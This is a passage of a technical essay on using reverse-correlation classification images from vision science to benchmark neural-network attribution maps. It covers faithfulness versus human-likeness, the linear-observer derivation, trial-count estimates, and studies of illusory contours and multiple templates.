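# Reverse correlation from vision science as a check on machine saliency claims

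## What it means to ask which parts of an image mattered

Reverse correlation is a family of experimental methods for finding which parts of an image, or which components of a sound, drive a judgment. The experimenter adds random changes to the stimulus, collects answers over many trials, and relates the changes to the answers. Machine-learning researchers ask a similar question about neural networks, usually with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region of an image for its part in the network's output. Both methods produce a coloured overlay on a picture, so a map made from people's answers might serve as a check on one made from a network.

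A person and a network are each shown a photograph of a husky standing on grass and asked whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. Both choose dog. Each answer comes with a heat map, with warm colours over the regions that mattered, and in both maps the warmest region is the animal's head. This resemblance alone does not show that the network recognises dogs roughly as people do, or that its map is accurate.

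### A judgment made in noise

Psychophysics studies how physical stimuli relate to perception. On each trial of an experiment, an observer, which can be a person or a network, receives a stimulus and gives one of a fixed set of answers. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the stimulus is a pair of images and the observer has to pick the only one that contains a target, so blind guessing scores 50%.

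Craig Abbey, a vision researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives a small example of the problem in SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis*. The viewer sees ten pairs of grainy images and picks the image in each pair that has a faint blurred blob at its centre. A simple model that uses the seemingly obvious strategy of choosing the image with the brighter centre gets six pairs right, while most people get many or all of them. Abbey guesses that people compare the centre with the background around it. The scores alone can't confirm this, since many strategies could produce the same score.

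The grain is external noise, random variation that the experimenter adds to the pixels and records. Noise can raise the threshold, the lowest contrast at which an observer can do the task to a set standard, such as 75% correct. *Using Noise to Characterize Vision*, by Allard, Faubert and Pelli, illustrates this with a striped pattern whose threshold stays flat while the noise is too faint to see, then rises in proportion to the noise contrast. Experimenters keep the target near threshold so that observers make many mistakes, which are useful because on some trials the noise happens to resemble the target and influences the answer. Averaging the recorded noise according to the answers yields a classification image, a map of the weight each pixel carried in the decision. Abbey's group typically runs at least 2,000 trials for a task like the one with the blobs.

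Suppose an observer in effect multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a criterion. Those weights are the observer's template, which the classification image estimates. But people often answer differently when they see the same noisy image again, which vision scientists attribute to internal noise, or variability inside the observer. A trained classifier in ordinary use always returns the same scores for the same pixels.

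The method came from hearing research. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, traces it to 1965, when he was a graduate student in an auditory laboratory. In 1971 he and Lovell generated tones and noise by computer and regressed listeners' ratings of whether a tone was present on the energy at each frequency. Some frequencies had negative weights, meaning that energy there made listeners less likely to report a tone, which a single filter tuned to the tone would not predict. Physiologists applied the same logic to single neurons by presenting random stimuli and averaging those that came just before the cell fired. This average estimates the cell's receptive field, the pattern of stimulation that drives it. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, cite such studies of cells in the retina, the thalamus and the primary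 visual cortex. Ahumada brought the method to human vision in 1996 with a vernier task, in which the observer judges whether two line segments are level. He served as the observer for 1,600 trials. Only the line on the right moved, so an ideal observer would need to look only at that line, but his classification image had weights on both lines because he had been comparing them. Other laboratories then used the technique to study contrast detection and illusory contours, as *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* recounts, and later objects and faces. For faces, laying the noise over a blurred base image cut the number of trials from thousands to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*.

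### A classifier and its attribution map

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns one number for each class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier $f$ assigns to class $c$ given the image $x$. The classifier computes these probabilities from raw class scores, and its answer is the class with the highest score. An attribution method takes the same image and a chosen class, and returns a map $M_c$ with one value per pixel or region. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made an early version of this map from gradients, which measure how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. Other methods hide pieces of the image and record how the score changes.

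The map depends on both the class the researcher picks and the alternatives it is compared with. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu, yet be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. They distinguish pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and note that most tests of attribution maps cover only the pointwise kind. This matters for any comparison with people, because two-choice experiments are contrastive by design. In the husky example, the person's map concerns the choice between dog and wolf. An attribution map for "husky" in a network with a thousand classes concerns something broader, so the two maps could disagree without either being wrong.

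### Three meanings of saliency

Machine-learning papers mostly call attribution maps "saliency maps", a name vision science was already using for other things. *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization*, a review of eye-movement methods, says the term causes confusion and is used for both predictors of gaze and heat maps of gaze.

In its older sense, "salient" means eye-catching. A red object among many blue ones stands out, whatever the viewer is doing. *Computational modeling of visual salience alteration and its application to eye-movement data* credits Koch and Ullman with the idea of a saliency map, a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each region is. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for research on visual distraction, would reserve "salience map" for conspicuity that comes from the stimulus alone, and use "priority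 map" when the map also reflects the viewer's task and past experience. If the husky wears a scarlet collar, the collar is salient in the older sense even though it has no bearing on whether the animal is a dog or a wolf.

Where people look is a separate question, which an eye tracker can answer. People tend to look at high-contrast regions, but 't Hart, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *Fixations on objects in natural scenes*, argue that contrast need not be the cause, since the most important objects in a scene may also have high contrast. To separate the effects of contrast and importance, they defined an object's importance as the probability that observers name it as characteristic of the scene. They then altered the contrast of often-named or rarely named objects and tracked where people looked.

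Looking at a region is also not the same as using it. When people see a face, their first fixation tends to land around the nose, on a patch that one study described as featureless, although the eyes and mouth are the crucial features for identification (*Examining holistic processing strategies in dogs and humans through gaze behavior* collects the findings). People can see the eyes without looking directly at them. *Putting Culture Under the 'Spotlight' Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition* tested this by letting observers see a face only through a window around the point of gaze, 2, 5 or 8 degrees of visual angle wide. Western observers fixated the eyes, and to some extent the mouth, at every width. East Asian observers did much the same with the two narrower windows, but at 8 degrees their fixations shifted elsewhere. The natural interpretation is that both groups need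 the same information but differ in whether they look straight at it when they have the choice. This inference is indirect, because it assumes that what people inspect through a small window is also what they use with a wider view. Still, a gaze map from the 8-degree condition would have suggested a difference in information use that the results from the narrower windows did not support.

Attribution maps are meant to show what drives a model's decision. Reverse correlation has the same aim in studies of people, which makes it a more natural comparison for attribution maps than eye tracking.

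### Faithfulness and human-likeness

The husky example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution map shows what the network used. Human-likeness is how far the network uses the same image information as people do. Faithfulness depends only on the map and the network, while human-likeness depends on the network and people, whether or not anyone has drawn a map.

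Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a classifier that shows why a saliency map's agreement with a person's map is different from its faithfulness to the classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It would label a husky on grass correctly because there was no snow. An attribution map that highlighted the dog's head would then match a person's map but misrepresent what the classifier used, while a map that highlighted the ground would be faithful but look nothing like the person's. Both maps would describe the same classifier, so it would be equally unlike a person in either case.

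Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could detect the fault by showing 27 graduate students with machine-learning training ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw maps from LIME, the attribution method introduced in the paper, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An attribution map can therefore be valuable where it differs from what a person would have marked. *LIMEtree* (2020) later raised a doubt about the husky picture. LIME hides segments of an image and measures how the output changes, but if it fills a patch of snow with the patch's average colour, the result is off-white and still looks like snow. This casts doubt on the map more than on the classifier's dependence on snow, which Ribeiro and colleagues had created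 through their choice of training photographs and seen in its predictions for the other 60.

Researchers on explanation methods use a third term, plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility is a property of the map, and a map can be very plausible even if it is unfaithful and the network is very alien. They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

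Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, trained an attribution method to produce maps that resemble human gaze maps, and used the resemblance as their measure of plausibility. Plausibility rose for both image classifiers and object detectors that find vehicles and people in driving scenes, but faithfulness fell for the classifiers and rose for the detectors. It seems that no general rule connects plausibility and faithfulness, at least for gaze.

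Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no known right answer to compare a map against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. For images the usual proxy is deletion. Elisha and colleagues black out the 10% of pixels that a map ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track how the class probabilities change. If the map is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should fall early. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a study of medical models that handle both images and text, tests attribution maps separately against human judgment and against the network's behavior. The first test scores the maps against regions that radiologists marked. The second covers each of 256 image patches in turn,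 records how much the model's preference for its answer drops, and scores the maps against those drops.

### Human maps as a benchmark

The proposal is to use human maps from reverse correlation as a benchmark for attribution maps, and to rate a method more highly the closer its maps come to the human ones. Researchers have already tried this with other kinds of human data. For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), Mohseni and Ragan asked 10 people to outline the area most important for recognising the object in each of 100 photographs. They combined the outlines into weighted masks and used these to score LIME's maps for Inception v3, a Google network. Precision, the share of LIME's highlighted area that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of the human area that LIME also highlighted, was 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan took the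 low precision as a sign that LIME was highlighting irrelevant regions. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) went further and treated human attention as a "ground truth" for tasks that depend on attention, but found that the value of the comparison varied from case to case for higher-level vision tasks.

Reverse correlation would improve the human side of such a benchmark. A contour records what people believe matters, and they may be wrong. For example, someone might mistakenly think they find Abbey's blobs by brightness alone. A classification image is computed from people's answers, so they do not need to know how they do the task. The same experiment can also be run on a network, which receives the same noisy images and gives answers of the same form. A practical obstacle is that a classification image summarizes a whole experiment, typically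 with one or two targets and thousands of trials, whereas an attribution map usually belongs to a single photograph.

Some evidence also supports the proposal. When Liu and colleagues tested object detectors, human gaze maps generally scored higher on faithfulness than gradient-based attribution maps, so where people looked was a better guide to what the detector depended on than maps computed from the detector itself. But the benchmark can measure faithfulness only if the network uses what people use, and Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests altogether. In one of Mohseni and Ragan's photographs, two of the patches that LIME highlighted were outside the cat. Scored against the human mask, these patches would count as errors even if Inception had relied on them.

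## Classification images: recovering an observer's template from noise

In a Kanizsa square, four black discs, each with a quarter cut away, sit at the corners of an empty patch with their cut-outs facing inwards. Most viewers see a sharp-edged square lying on top of the discs, even though the gaps between them are blank. The discs are called inducers, and the edges seen across the gaps are called illusory contours. Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000), in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, asked whether people rely on illusory contours when they judge the square's shape. Scores alone could not show this, for the same reason that they could not show how people find Abbey's blobs, so Gold and colleagues ran a classification-image experiment.

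### Four piles of noise

The method needs two signals. Gold and colleagues made theirs by turning the inducers 1.75 degrees, which bows the sides of the square slightly outwards (a "fat" square) or inwards (a "thin" one). On each trial the computer picked one at random and added a fresh field of Gaussian white noise, 100 by 100 pixels, that covered the whole figure. Each pixel's noise value was drawn from a bell curve centred on zero ("Gaussian"), independently of its neighbours ("white"). The observer saw the result for half a second, pressed a key for fat or thin, and heard a high or low tone as feedback. An adaptive procedure adjusted the contrast of the figure to keep the observer at 75% correct.

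The computer stores the noise field from every trial. Two signals and two answers make four kinds of trial, so the noise fields go into four piles. Write $X$ for the thin square and $Y$ for the fat one, and let $N_{XY}$ be the pixel-by-pixel average of the noise fields from all trials on which the signal was $X$ and the observer answered $Y$. The classification image is

$$C = (N_{XX} + N_{YX}) - (N_{XY} + N_{YY})$$

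The first bracket contains the noise from trials where the observer answered "thin", and the second contains the noise from trials where the answer was "fat". Extra light made the observer more likely to answer "thin" where $C$ is bright and "fat" where it is dark. If a pixel had no influence on the answers, its noise averages roughly zero in all four piles, so it appears mid-grey.

### The linear observer

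To say what $C$ estimates, one needs a model of how the observer reaches an answer. The usual one is the linear observer, which Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, call the linear amplifier model. On a trial with signal $I_S$, where $S$ is either $X$ or $Y$, the observer forms a decision value

$$s = (I_S + N)\cdot T + Z$$

and answers $X$ if $s$ is at least as large as a criterion $a$, and $Y$ otherwise. Here $T$ is the template, the dot stands for the weighted sum over pixels, and $Z$ is the internal noise, which takes a new random value on each trial. For telling two signals apart in white noise, the ideal template is the difference between them, $I_X - I_Y$, but the model allows any template, including a bad one.

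The classification image recovers $T$ for the following reason. Hold the signal fixed. The noise can then affect the answer only through a single number, $t = N\cdot T$, which is how well that trial's noise happens to match the template. Any noise field splits into a piece that lies along the template and a remainder $M$ that does not overlap with it:

$$N = \frac{t}{|T|^2}\,T + M, \qquad M\cdot T = 0$$

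Here $|T|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The remainder contributes nothing to the decision value. In Gaussian white noise it is also statistically independent of $t$, so the answer carries no information about it and its expected average is zero in every pile. For the pile with signal $S$ and answer $R$, this leaves

$$E[N_{SR}] = \frac{E[t \mid S, R]}{|T|^2}\,T$$

So each of the four averages is, in expectation, a multiple of the same template. The multiple is positive in the two piles where the observer answered $X$, since a high $t$ pushes the decision value over the criterion, and negative in the two piles where the answer was $Y$. Subtracting the $Y$ piles from the $X$ piles therefore makes all four contributions add up:

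$$E[C] = kT, \qquad k > 0$$

The constant $k$ depends on the strength of the external and internal noise and on how often the observer is right, so the experiment gives the relative weights of the pixels but not their absolute size. The absolute size does not matter, because an observer whose template, internal noise and criterion were all doubled would give exactly the same answers.

The same algebra shows that the template is clearer in the noise from errors than in the noise from correct trials. To cause an error, the noise has to overcome the signal, so it must resemble the template (or its negative) more strongly than on a correct trial. For an unbiased observer at 75% correct, the template is three times as strong in the average of an error pile as in the average of a correct pile. Although there are only a third as many errors to average, the template still stands out from the leftover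 noise about 1.7 times as clearly in the error piles. This is why the formula adds up four averages instead of pooling all the noise fields by answer. Pooling would also recover the template, but at 75% correct it would need a third more trials to recover it equally well. If the observer favours one answer, the two signals' piles need a different weighting, and *Optimal methods for calculating classification images* (Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, 2002) deals with weighted sums of this kind.

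The derivation also assumes white noise. If the noise values of neighbouring pixels are correlated, a pixel that the observer ignores will get a spurious weight from a neighbour that the observer uses. Multiplying each noise field by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix before averaging corrects for these correlations. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* applies the four-pile formula in this form, and calls the linear template a "strong" assumption. People often deviate from a linear template, and the consequences depend on how they deviate.

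### What a map costs in trials

The result $E[C] = kT$ describes an average over infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. After a finite number of trials, the classification image is the scaled template plus noise that has not averaged away, and in a large image this noise can be much stronger than the template.

A simplified experiment shows how large the problem is. The screen shows only noise, with variance 1 at each pixel, and the observer answers $X$ and $Y$ equally often. The template has unit length, $|T| = 1$, so the external noise adds a variance of 1 to the decision value, and the internal noise adds the same amount. We score each answer as $R = +1$ for $X$ and $R = -1$ for $Y$, multiply each trial's noise field by its score, and average over $n$ trials. The result is half the difference between the average of the $X$ pile and the average of the $Y$ pile.

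The template's share of this estimate is $E[Rt]$. The decision value $s = t + Z$ has variance 2, and its correlation with $t$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. Since $R$ is the sign of $s$, and the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$,

$$E[Rt] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.564$$

The estimate therefore contains the template at 0.564 of its full strength, and the square of that is $1/\pi$, or about 0.318. Multiplying a pixel's noise by $+1$ or $-1$ leaves its variance at about 1, so after averaging over $n$ trials each pixel has a leftover variance of $1/n$. Over $p$ pixels this adds up to $p/n$. The squared length of the whole estimate is then about $0.318 + p/n$, and its correlation with the true template is

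$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.318}{0.318 + p/n}}$$

Strictly, $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, which equals their correlation when the template's weights average zero. It approaches 1 as the number of trials increases and 0 as the number of pixels increases. With 64 by 64 pixels and 10,000 trials, $p/n$ is 0.41 and $r$ is $\sqrt{0.318/0.728}$, or 0.66. With 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, and the same number of trials, $p/n$ is 5.02 and $r$ falls to 0.24.

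| Image size | Pixels | Expected correlation after 10,000 trials | Trials needed for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 0.66 | about 55,000 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 0.49 | about 134,000 |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 0.24 | about 672,000 |

Using each map to predict the observer's answers on new noise shows what these correlations mean in practice. With this much internal noise, even the true template predicts only 75% of the answers. A map that correlates 0.66 with the template predicts about 65%, and one that correlates 0.24 predicts about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

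Showing a signal makes the estimate slightly worse. If the observer answers correctly 75% of the time and the analyst uses the four-pile formula, the 0.318 drops to 0.269, and the correlation for the 64 by 64 image drops from 0.66 to 0.63.

With human observers, the main limit is time. Gold and Shubel (2006), in *The spatiotemporal properties of visual completion measured by response classification*, report that their observers completed about 1,000 trials in an hour. At that rate, one person would need 672 hours to produce a map of a 224 by 224 image with a correlation of 0.9. A network with no internal noise would need half as many trials, because 0.318 becomes 0.637, and at a thousand images a second it would finish in under six minutes. The human map will therefore nearly always be noisier than the network's. A low correlation between the two may result from too few human trials and be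 little evidence of how either observer works.

### Getting by with fewer trials

The accuracy of the estimated template depends on the ratio of pixels to trials, so a practical way to improve it is to estimate fewer independent weights. The experimenter can do this by showing coarser noise. If the noise on a 224 by 224 image comes in uniform blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, there are only 784 weights to estimate, and 10,000 trials give an expected correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.24. The 0.90 figure assumes that the observer's template is also uniform within each block. This method cannot recover any finer detail in the template, however many trials the observer completes.

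Smoothing does something similar after the experiment. Gold and colleagues had 10,000 pixels and 10,000 trials per map. Under the assumptions of the example, with a signal present, their raw maps would have correlated about 0.46 with the template. They replaced each pixel with a weighted average of the 5 by 5 patch around it, using weights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 in each direction. This cuts the variance of the remaining noise about eighteenfold. If smoothing left the template unchanged, the correlation would rise to about 0.91. A template made of narrow stripes would lose some contrast too, so the real gain was probably smaller.

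A more flexible approach is to fit the weights by regression. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* credits Knoblauch and Maloney with the proposal to use a generalized linear model, which in this setting is a formula for the probability of each answer:

$$P(R = X \mid N, S) = F(w\cdot N + b_S)$$

$F$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, $w$ is the estimated template, and $b_S$ absorbs the effect of the signal and the criterion. The analyst picks the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. The averaging method needs Gaussian noise so that the remainder $M$ is independent of $t$, but the regression does not, because it models the answers given the noise and requires no assumption about how the noise arose. This is useful for sounds, whose power spectrum is not normally distributed.

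Regression alone doesn't reduce the number of trials. With 50,176 weights and 10,000 trials, some set of weights will reproduce all 10,000 answers perfectly, even if the answers came from coin tosses. What helps is a prior, an assumption about what templates tend to look like. A smoothness prior penalises differences between adjacent weights, so the analyst maximises

$$\sum_{\text{trials}} \log P(R \mid N, S) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (w_i - w_j)^2$$

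A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother map. A sparsity prior instead favours maps made from a few components, such as patches or wave patterns.

Priors are risky because a strong smoothness penalty will produce a smooth map whether or not the observer's template is smooth. The usual safeguard is to set some trials aside, fit the weights on the rest, and choose the $\lambda$ whose weights best predict the answers on the trials left out. Prediction is also useful in itself. *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* (2010) uses logistic regression, a generalized linear model, to compute "decision images" for human faces. A decision image is a full set of weights, so it can predict a person's response to a face, which an outline around the important region cannot do.

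### Testing a map against chance

Leftover noise can look like structure, especially after smoothing, which turns isolated specks into blobs. Before interpreting a classification image, researchers therefore compare it with what they would expect from an observer whose answers were unrelated to the noise. For such an observer, every pixel of $C$ has an expected value of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2 \sum_i 1/n_i$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n_i$ is the number of trials in pile $i$. Dividing a pixel's value by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, which can be converted to a p-value.

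Gold and colleagues marked every pixel with $p < 0.001$. In a map of 10,000 pixels, about 10 would pass this test by chance. Their human maps had 327 marked pixels on average (range 139 to 539). That is far more than chance would produce, but the test doesn't identify which 10 or so are false alarms. Smoothing also makes neighbouring pixels similar, so false alarms tend to clump, and a small clump is weaker evidence than it looks.

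Someone who wants to trust each marked pixel can set a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the number of pixels gives a threshold of 0.000005 for a map of this size. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but will miss many pixels with a weak influence. Another option is to shuffle the answers among trials with the same signal, recompute the map many times, and record the most extreme pixel each time. Pixels in the original map then have to be more extreme than those recorded from the shuffled maps, which contain the same clumps.

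If a hypothesis concerns a particular region, it is more efficient to choose the region before looking at the map, average the unsmoothed pixels inside it, and test that average. Averaging cancels much of the leftover noise, and only one test is needed. This suggests that comparisons between people and networks should test whether both use a given region before testing whether their whole maps match.

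### What people used in the Kanizsa figures

Gold and colleagues had three observers each complete 10,000 trials in each of five conditions. Each condition took five to eight sessions over six to ten days. In the illusory condition, only the inducers appeared. In the real condition, thin curved lines joined the inducers, so the square's sides were physically present. In two occluded conditions, the square appeared to lie behind a surface with four holes. One used a thin ring around each inducer, and the other added a striped texture to strengthen the impression. In the fragmented condition, all the inducers faced the same way, and observers saw no square.

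For comparison, Gold and colleagues simulated an ideal observer for 10,000 trials per condition. Its classification images show where the useful information is. The ideal observer used the gaps between inducers only in the real condition, where the gaps contained lines. In the other four conditions, it used only the edges of the inducers.

The human maps were very different. In the illusory condition and both occluded conditions, people gave weight to the gaps, along the paths where they saw the missing edges. Each person's maps for these conditions looked nearly the same as their map for the real condition. Noise that happened to be lighter or darker in a gap changed their answers, even though the gap contained nothing useful for the task. In the fragmented condition this effect disappeared, and all three observers relied almost entirely on the top-left inducer.

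Ringach and Shapley, whose task Gold and colleagues adapted, had earlier found that people tell fat shapes from thin ones better with illusory squares than with fragmented ones. But people might have been using only the inducer edges in both cases, and using them more efficiently when they seemed to belong to one object. Ringach and Shapley also showed that performance drops when a mask disrupts the illusory contours, but the mask may have changed how the whole figure looked. The classification images rule out the explanation that people use only the physical edges, because the gaps would then have had no weight.

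The maps also showed differences between observers that the scores could not, because the procedure held everyone at 75% correct. One observer used both vertical sides of the square in every condition except the fragmented one, while the other two mostly used the left side. None of them used the horizontal sides much, perhaps because the words "fat" and "thin" drew attention to the vertical ones. Three observers are too few to treat an average of their maps as the way people do the task.

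A network trained to tell fat shapes from thin ones might learn something close to the ideal template and put all its weight on the inducer edges. A faithful attribution map would then differ from the human one, as with the husky classifier that relied on snow.

Gold and Shubel later studied how observers' use of the gaps develops over time. They replaced the single noise field with 43 successive frames of noise, each lasting about 12 milliseconds, and related the answers to the noise in each frame separately. This produced a "classification movie" of 430,000 values. Three observers contributed 30,000 trials per condition, which took them 26 days on average. The influence of noise in the gaps grew over the first 175 milliseconds, which fits the idea that the visual system needs time to complete the figure. Gold and Shubel caution that a classification image shows the template an observer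 applies to a task, and that it is a further assumption that the template matches what the observer sees.

### Contours or surfaces

The assumption turned out to matter. In *Reinterpreting Behavioral Receptive Fields*, Keane, Lu and colleagues (2013) agree that noise in the gaps changes people's answers, but argue that it works through the surface of the shape, not its contours. Dark inducers make the area they enclose look slightly lighter than the background. If noise lightens a sliver that lies inside the fat shape but outside the thin one, the sliver blends in with the light surface, the shape seems to extend further, and the observer answers "fat". If noise darkens the sliver, it looks like background, and the observer answers "thin".

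Unlike a pure contour account, this explanation predicts that light inducers should reverse the effect of the noise, because they make the enclosed surface look darker. Inducers that are half light and half dark should remove the effect.

Keane and colleagues showed observers rectangles that became visible as ovals drifted behind them. Two people completed 10,000 trials in each of six conditions, and another fifty completed 200 trials in each. Light noise in the slivers made "fat" responses more likely when the ovals were dark and "thin" responses more likely when they were light. When dark and light ovals were mixed, the maps had no visible features. The pattern was the same whether the sides of the rectangle were illusory or drawn.

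In another experiment, they doubled the size of the slivers and collected only a sixth as much data. The maps showed no recognisable pattern, but the average over a narrow strip fixed in advance still depended on the colour of the ovals ($p = 0.002$). They then removed the noise field and put two thin bars of random brightness in the slivers, on a patterned background that never changed. They repeatedly asked the observers to ignore the bars, yet all fifteen showed the effect. It vanished when the top and bottom of the figure looked disconnected, so that no surface was enclosed.

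Gold and colleagues' main finding still holds. People use regions that contain no information, but only when they see a complete shape. However, the stripes in the maps may not be pictures of the illusory contours themselves. They show where brightness changed the answers, and the reason could be an edge, a surface or something else. Keane and colleagues had to change the inducers to decide between these, because more trials of the original experiment would only have made the same ambiguous map sharper.

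In one condition, the ovals were mixed and the sides of the rectangle were drawn in white. People could do the task at much lower contrast than when the sides were illusory, so they were clearly using the drawn lines. The ideal observer's classification image showed those lines, but the human one was blank. A linear observer that relied on the lines would have left a trace of them in its classification image, so people must have been using them in a way that no single template describes.

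## When a classification image misrepresents the observer

The white lines missing from Keane and colleagues' map suggest that people do not always behave like a linear observer, which applies the same template in the same place on every trial. Some departures from that model produce a blank map, and others produce a clean, convincing map that does not describe any observer.

### Not knowing where to look

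Suppose an observer is looking for a thin bright line. On a single row of pixels its template is −1, +2, −1, so it responds best to a bright pixel with darker neighbours. But the observer is slightly unsure where the line will be. On a third of trials it applies the template one pixel too far left, on a third in the right place, and on a third one pixel too far right. The classification image estimates the average of the three:

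$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(-1,2,-1,0,0)+(0,-1,2,-1,0)+(0,0,-1,2,-1)\big]=\tfrac{1}{3}(-1,1,0,1,-1)$$

The map has a faint line on each side of the line's true position and nothing in between. If the range of positions is wider, the whole centre of the map goes blank, because the bright and dark parts of the shifted templates cancel. This is one possible explanation for Keane and colleagues' missing lines. A template with only positive weights, such as a blurred blob, would instead spread into a larger, fainter blob, and more trials don't help in either case.

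A more realistic observer would check every position and base its response on the best match. In pure noise, its map is still a weighted sum of shifted templates, with the same blurring and cancelling. This also matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over the image and whose training usually rewards them for giving the same answer wherever the object is.

Tjan and Nandy (2006) found a way to recover the template by making the target fairly strong and keeping the piles of noise separate. They call this a "clamped" signal, and *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes the method as an analysis of the noise that covered the target on trials with a wrong answer. Suppose an observer has to tell an X from an O, and answers "O" when shown a clear X. The noise on top of the X probably weakened it, and noise somewhere in the image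 probably looked a bit like an O. The weakening always happens where the X was, so averaging the noise from these trials gives a sharp negative image of the X template. The accidental O's turn up in different places, so they average to a faint haze, whose extent indicates how widely the observer was searching.

The usual four-pile formula would add this sharp image to blurred ones from other piles, so Tjan and Nandy don't combine them. The drawback is that a strong target leads to few errors, and the method depends on errors.

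*Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) shows what can happen to a classification image when no target fixes the position. Students practised detecting real faces at the centre of images filled with random dark blobs. The experimenters then switched to images of blobs alone without telling them. Over the next 480 images, the 173 students analysed reported a face 39% of the time. Their combined classification image had far stronger correlations than chance would produce, but it showed only scattered dark patches, somewhat more of them on the left. When Rieth and colleagues drew a face-sized oval on every image, the classification image from 201 other students had dark areas roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be.

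The likely reason is that students saw faces all over the image until the oval showed them where a face should be. But the data can't show whether each student saw faces in different places from trial to trial, or tended to see them in one place that differed from student to student, because either would scatter the group's map in the same way.

### Several templates in one observer

Position uncertainty is a special case of an observer having more than one template. An observer might also answer "yes" to either a bright spot or a dark one at the same location. In pure noise, the bright and dark spots on "yes" trials average out, so the classification image is blank even though the observer relies only on that spot. The noise there would still vary more on "yes" trials than on "no" trials, so a map of the variance would show the spot.

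Most categories need several templates, or at least seem to. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, devised a test for whether people really use them. A white square appeared in one of four positions (top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right), with noise over all four. The observer only had to say whether it was at the top or the bottom. One way to do this is with a single template for "top" that adds up the light in both top positions. The ideal observer instead keeps a separate template for each position and combines them. If $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the image supports "top left" and "top right", its total evidence for "top" is

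$$\log\left(e^{a}+e^{b}\right)$$

A small increase in $a$ raises this total by a fraction $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$ of the increase. When the square is at the top left, $a$ tends to be larger than $b$. If $a$ is larger by 1, noise in the left position has a weight of 0.73 and noise in the right position has a weight of 0.27. An observer with a single template computes $a+b$, so both positions have the same weight wherever the square is.

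An ordinary classification image would miss this difference because it averages over trials with the square on the left and on the right, which gives both kinds of observer equal weights on the two top positions. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin instead sorted the trials into eight piles, one for each combination of the four signals and two answers. They compared the weight of the position that held the square with the weight of its neighbour on the same row. The ratio was exactly 1 for a simulated single-template observer and about 2.5 for a simulated multiple-template one. It was also about 2.5 for four people, who each completed 4,000 trials. On the rare trials where the two models strongly predicted opposite answers, people gave the answer the multiple-template model predicted 113 times out of 135.

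The result was less clear in a harder task. Three people judged whether the stripes in a pattern were narrow or wide, while the stripes also tilted left or right at random. Their maps depended on the tilt, which a single template per category can't explain. But the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template model, and its maps covered a wider range of stripe widths and tilts than the human maps did. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin conclude that any adequate model needs several templates, but they don't claim that theirs is the right one.

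A network that recognises huskies from the front and from the side may also use different pixels for each view. An attribution map for one photograph covers only one view, so it would be unfair to compare it with a classification image averaged over both. It is better to compare the map with a classification image computed only from the noise on trials where people saw that photograph.

### Averaging over people

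Researchers often average over people as well as trials because one person's map is very noisy. The averaged map can be misleading even when every person is a perfectly linear observer and has completed enough trials for an exact map.

Suppose half the observers in a face task use only the left eye of the face, and half use only the right. With the weights on the two eyes written as a pair, the individual maps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The group map is their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which shows both eyes as equally bright though no observer uses both.

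Now compare two networks with the group map, using the cosine as the match score. A network that uses both eyes equally has a template proportional to the group map, so it scores a perfect 1. A network that uses only the left eye, exactly as half the people do, scores

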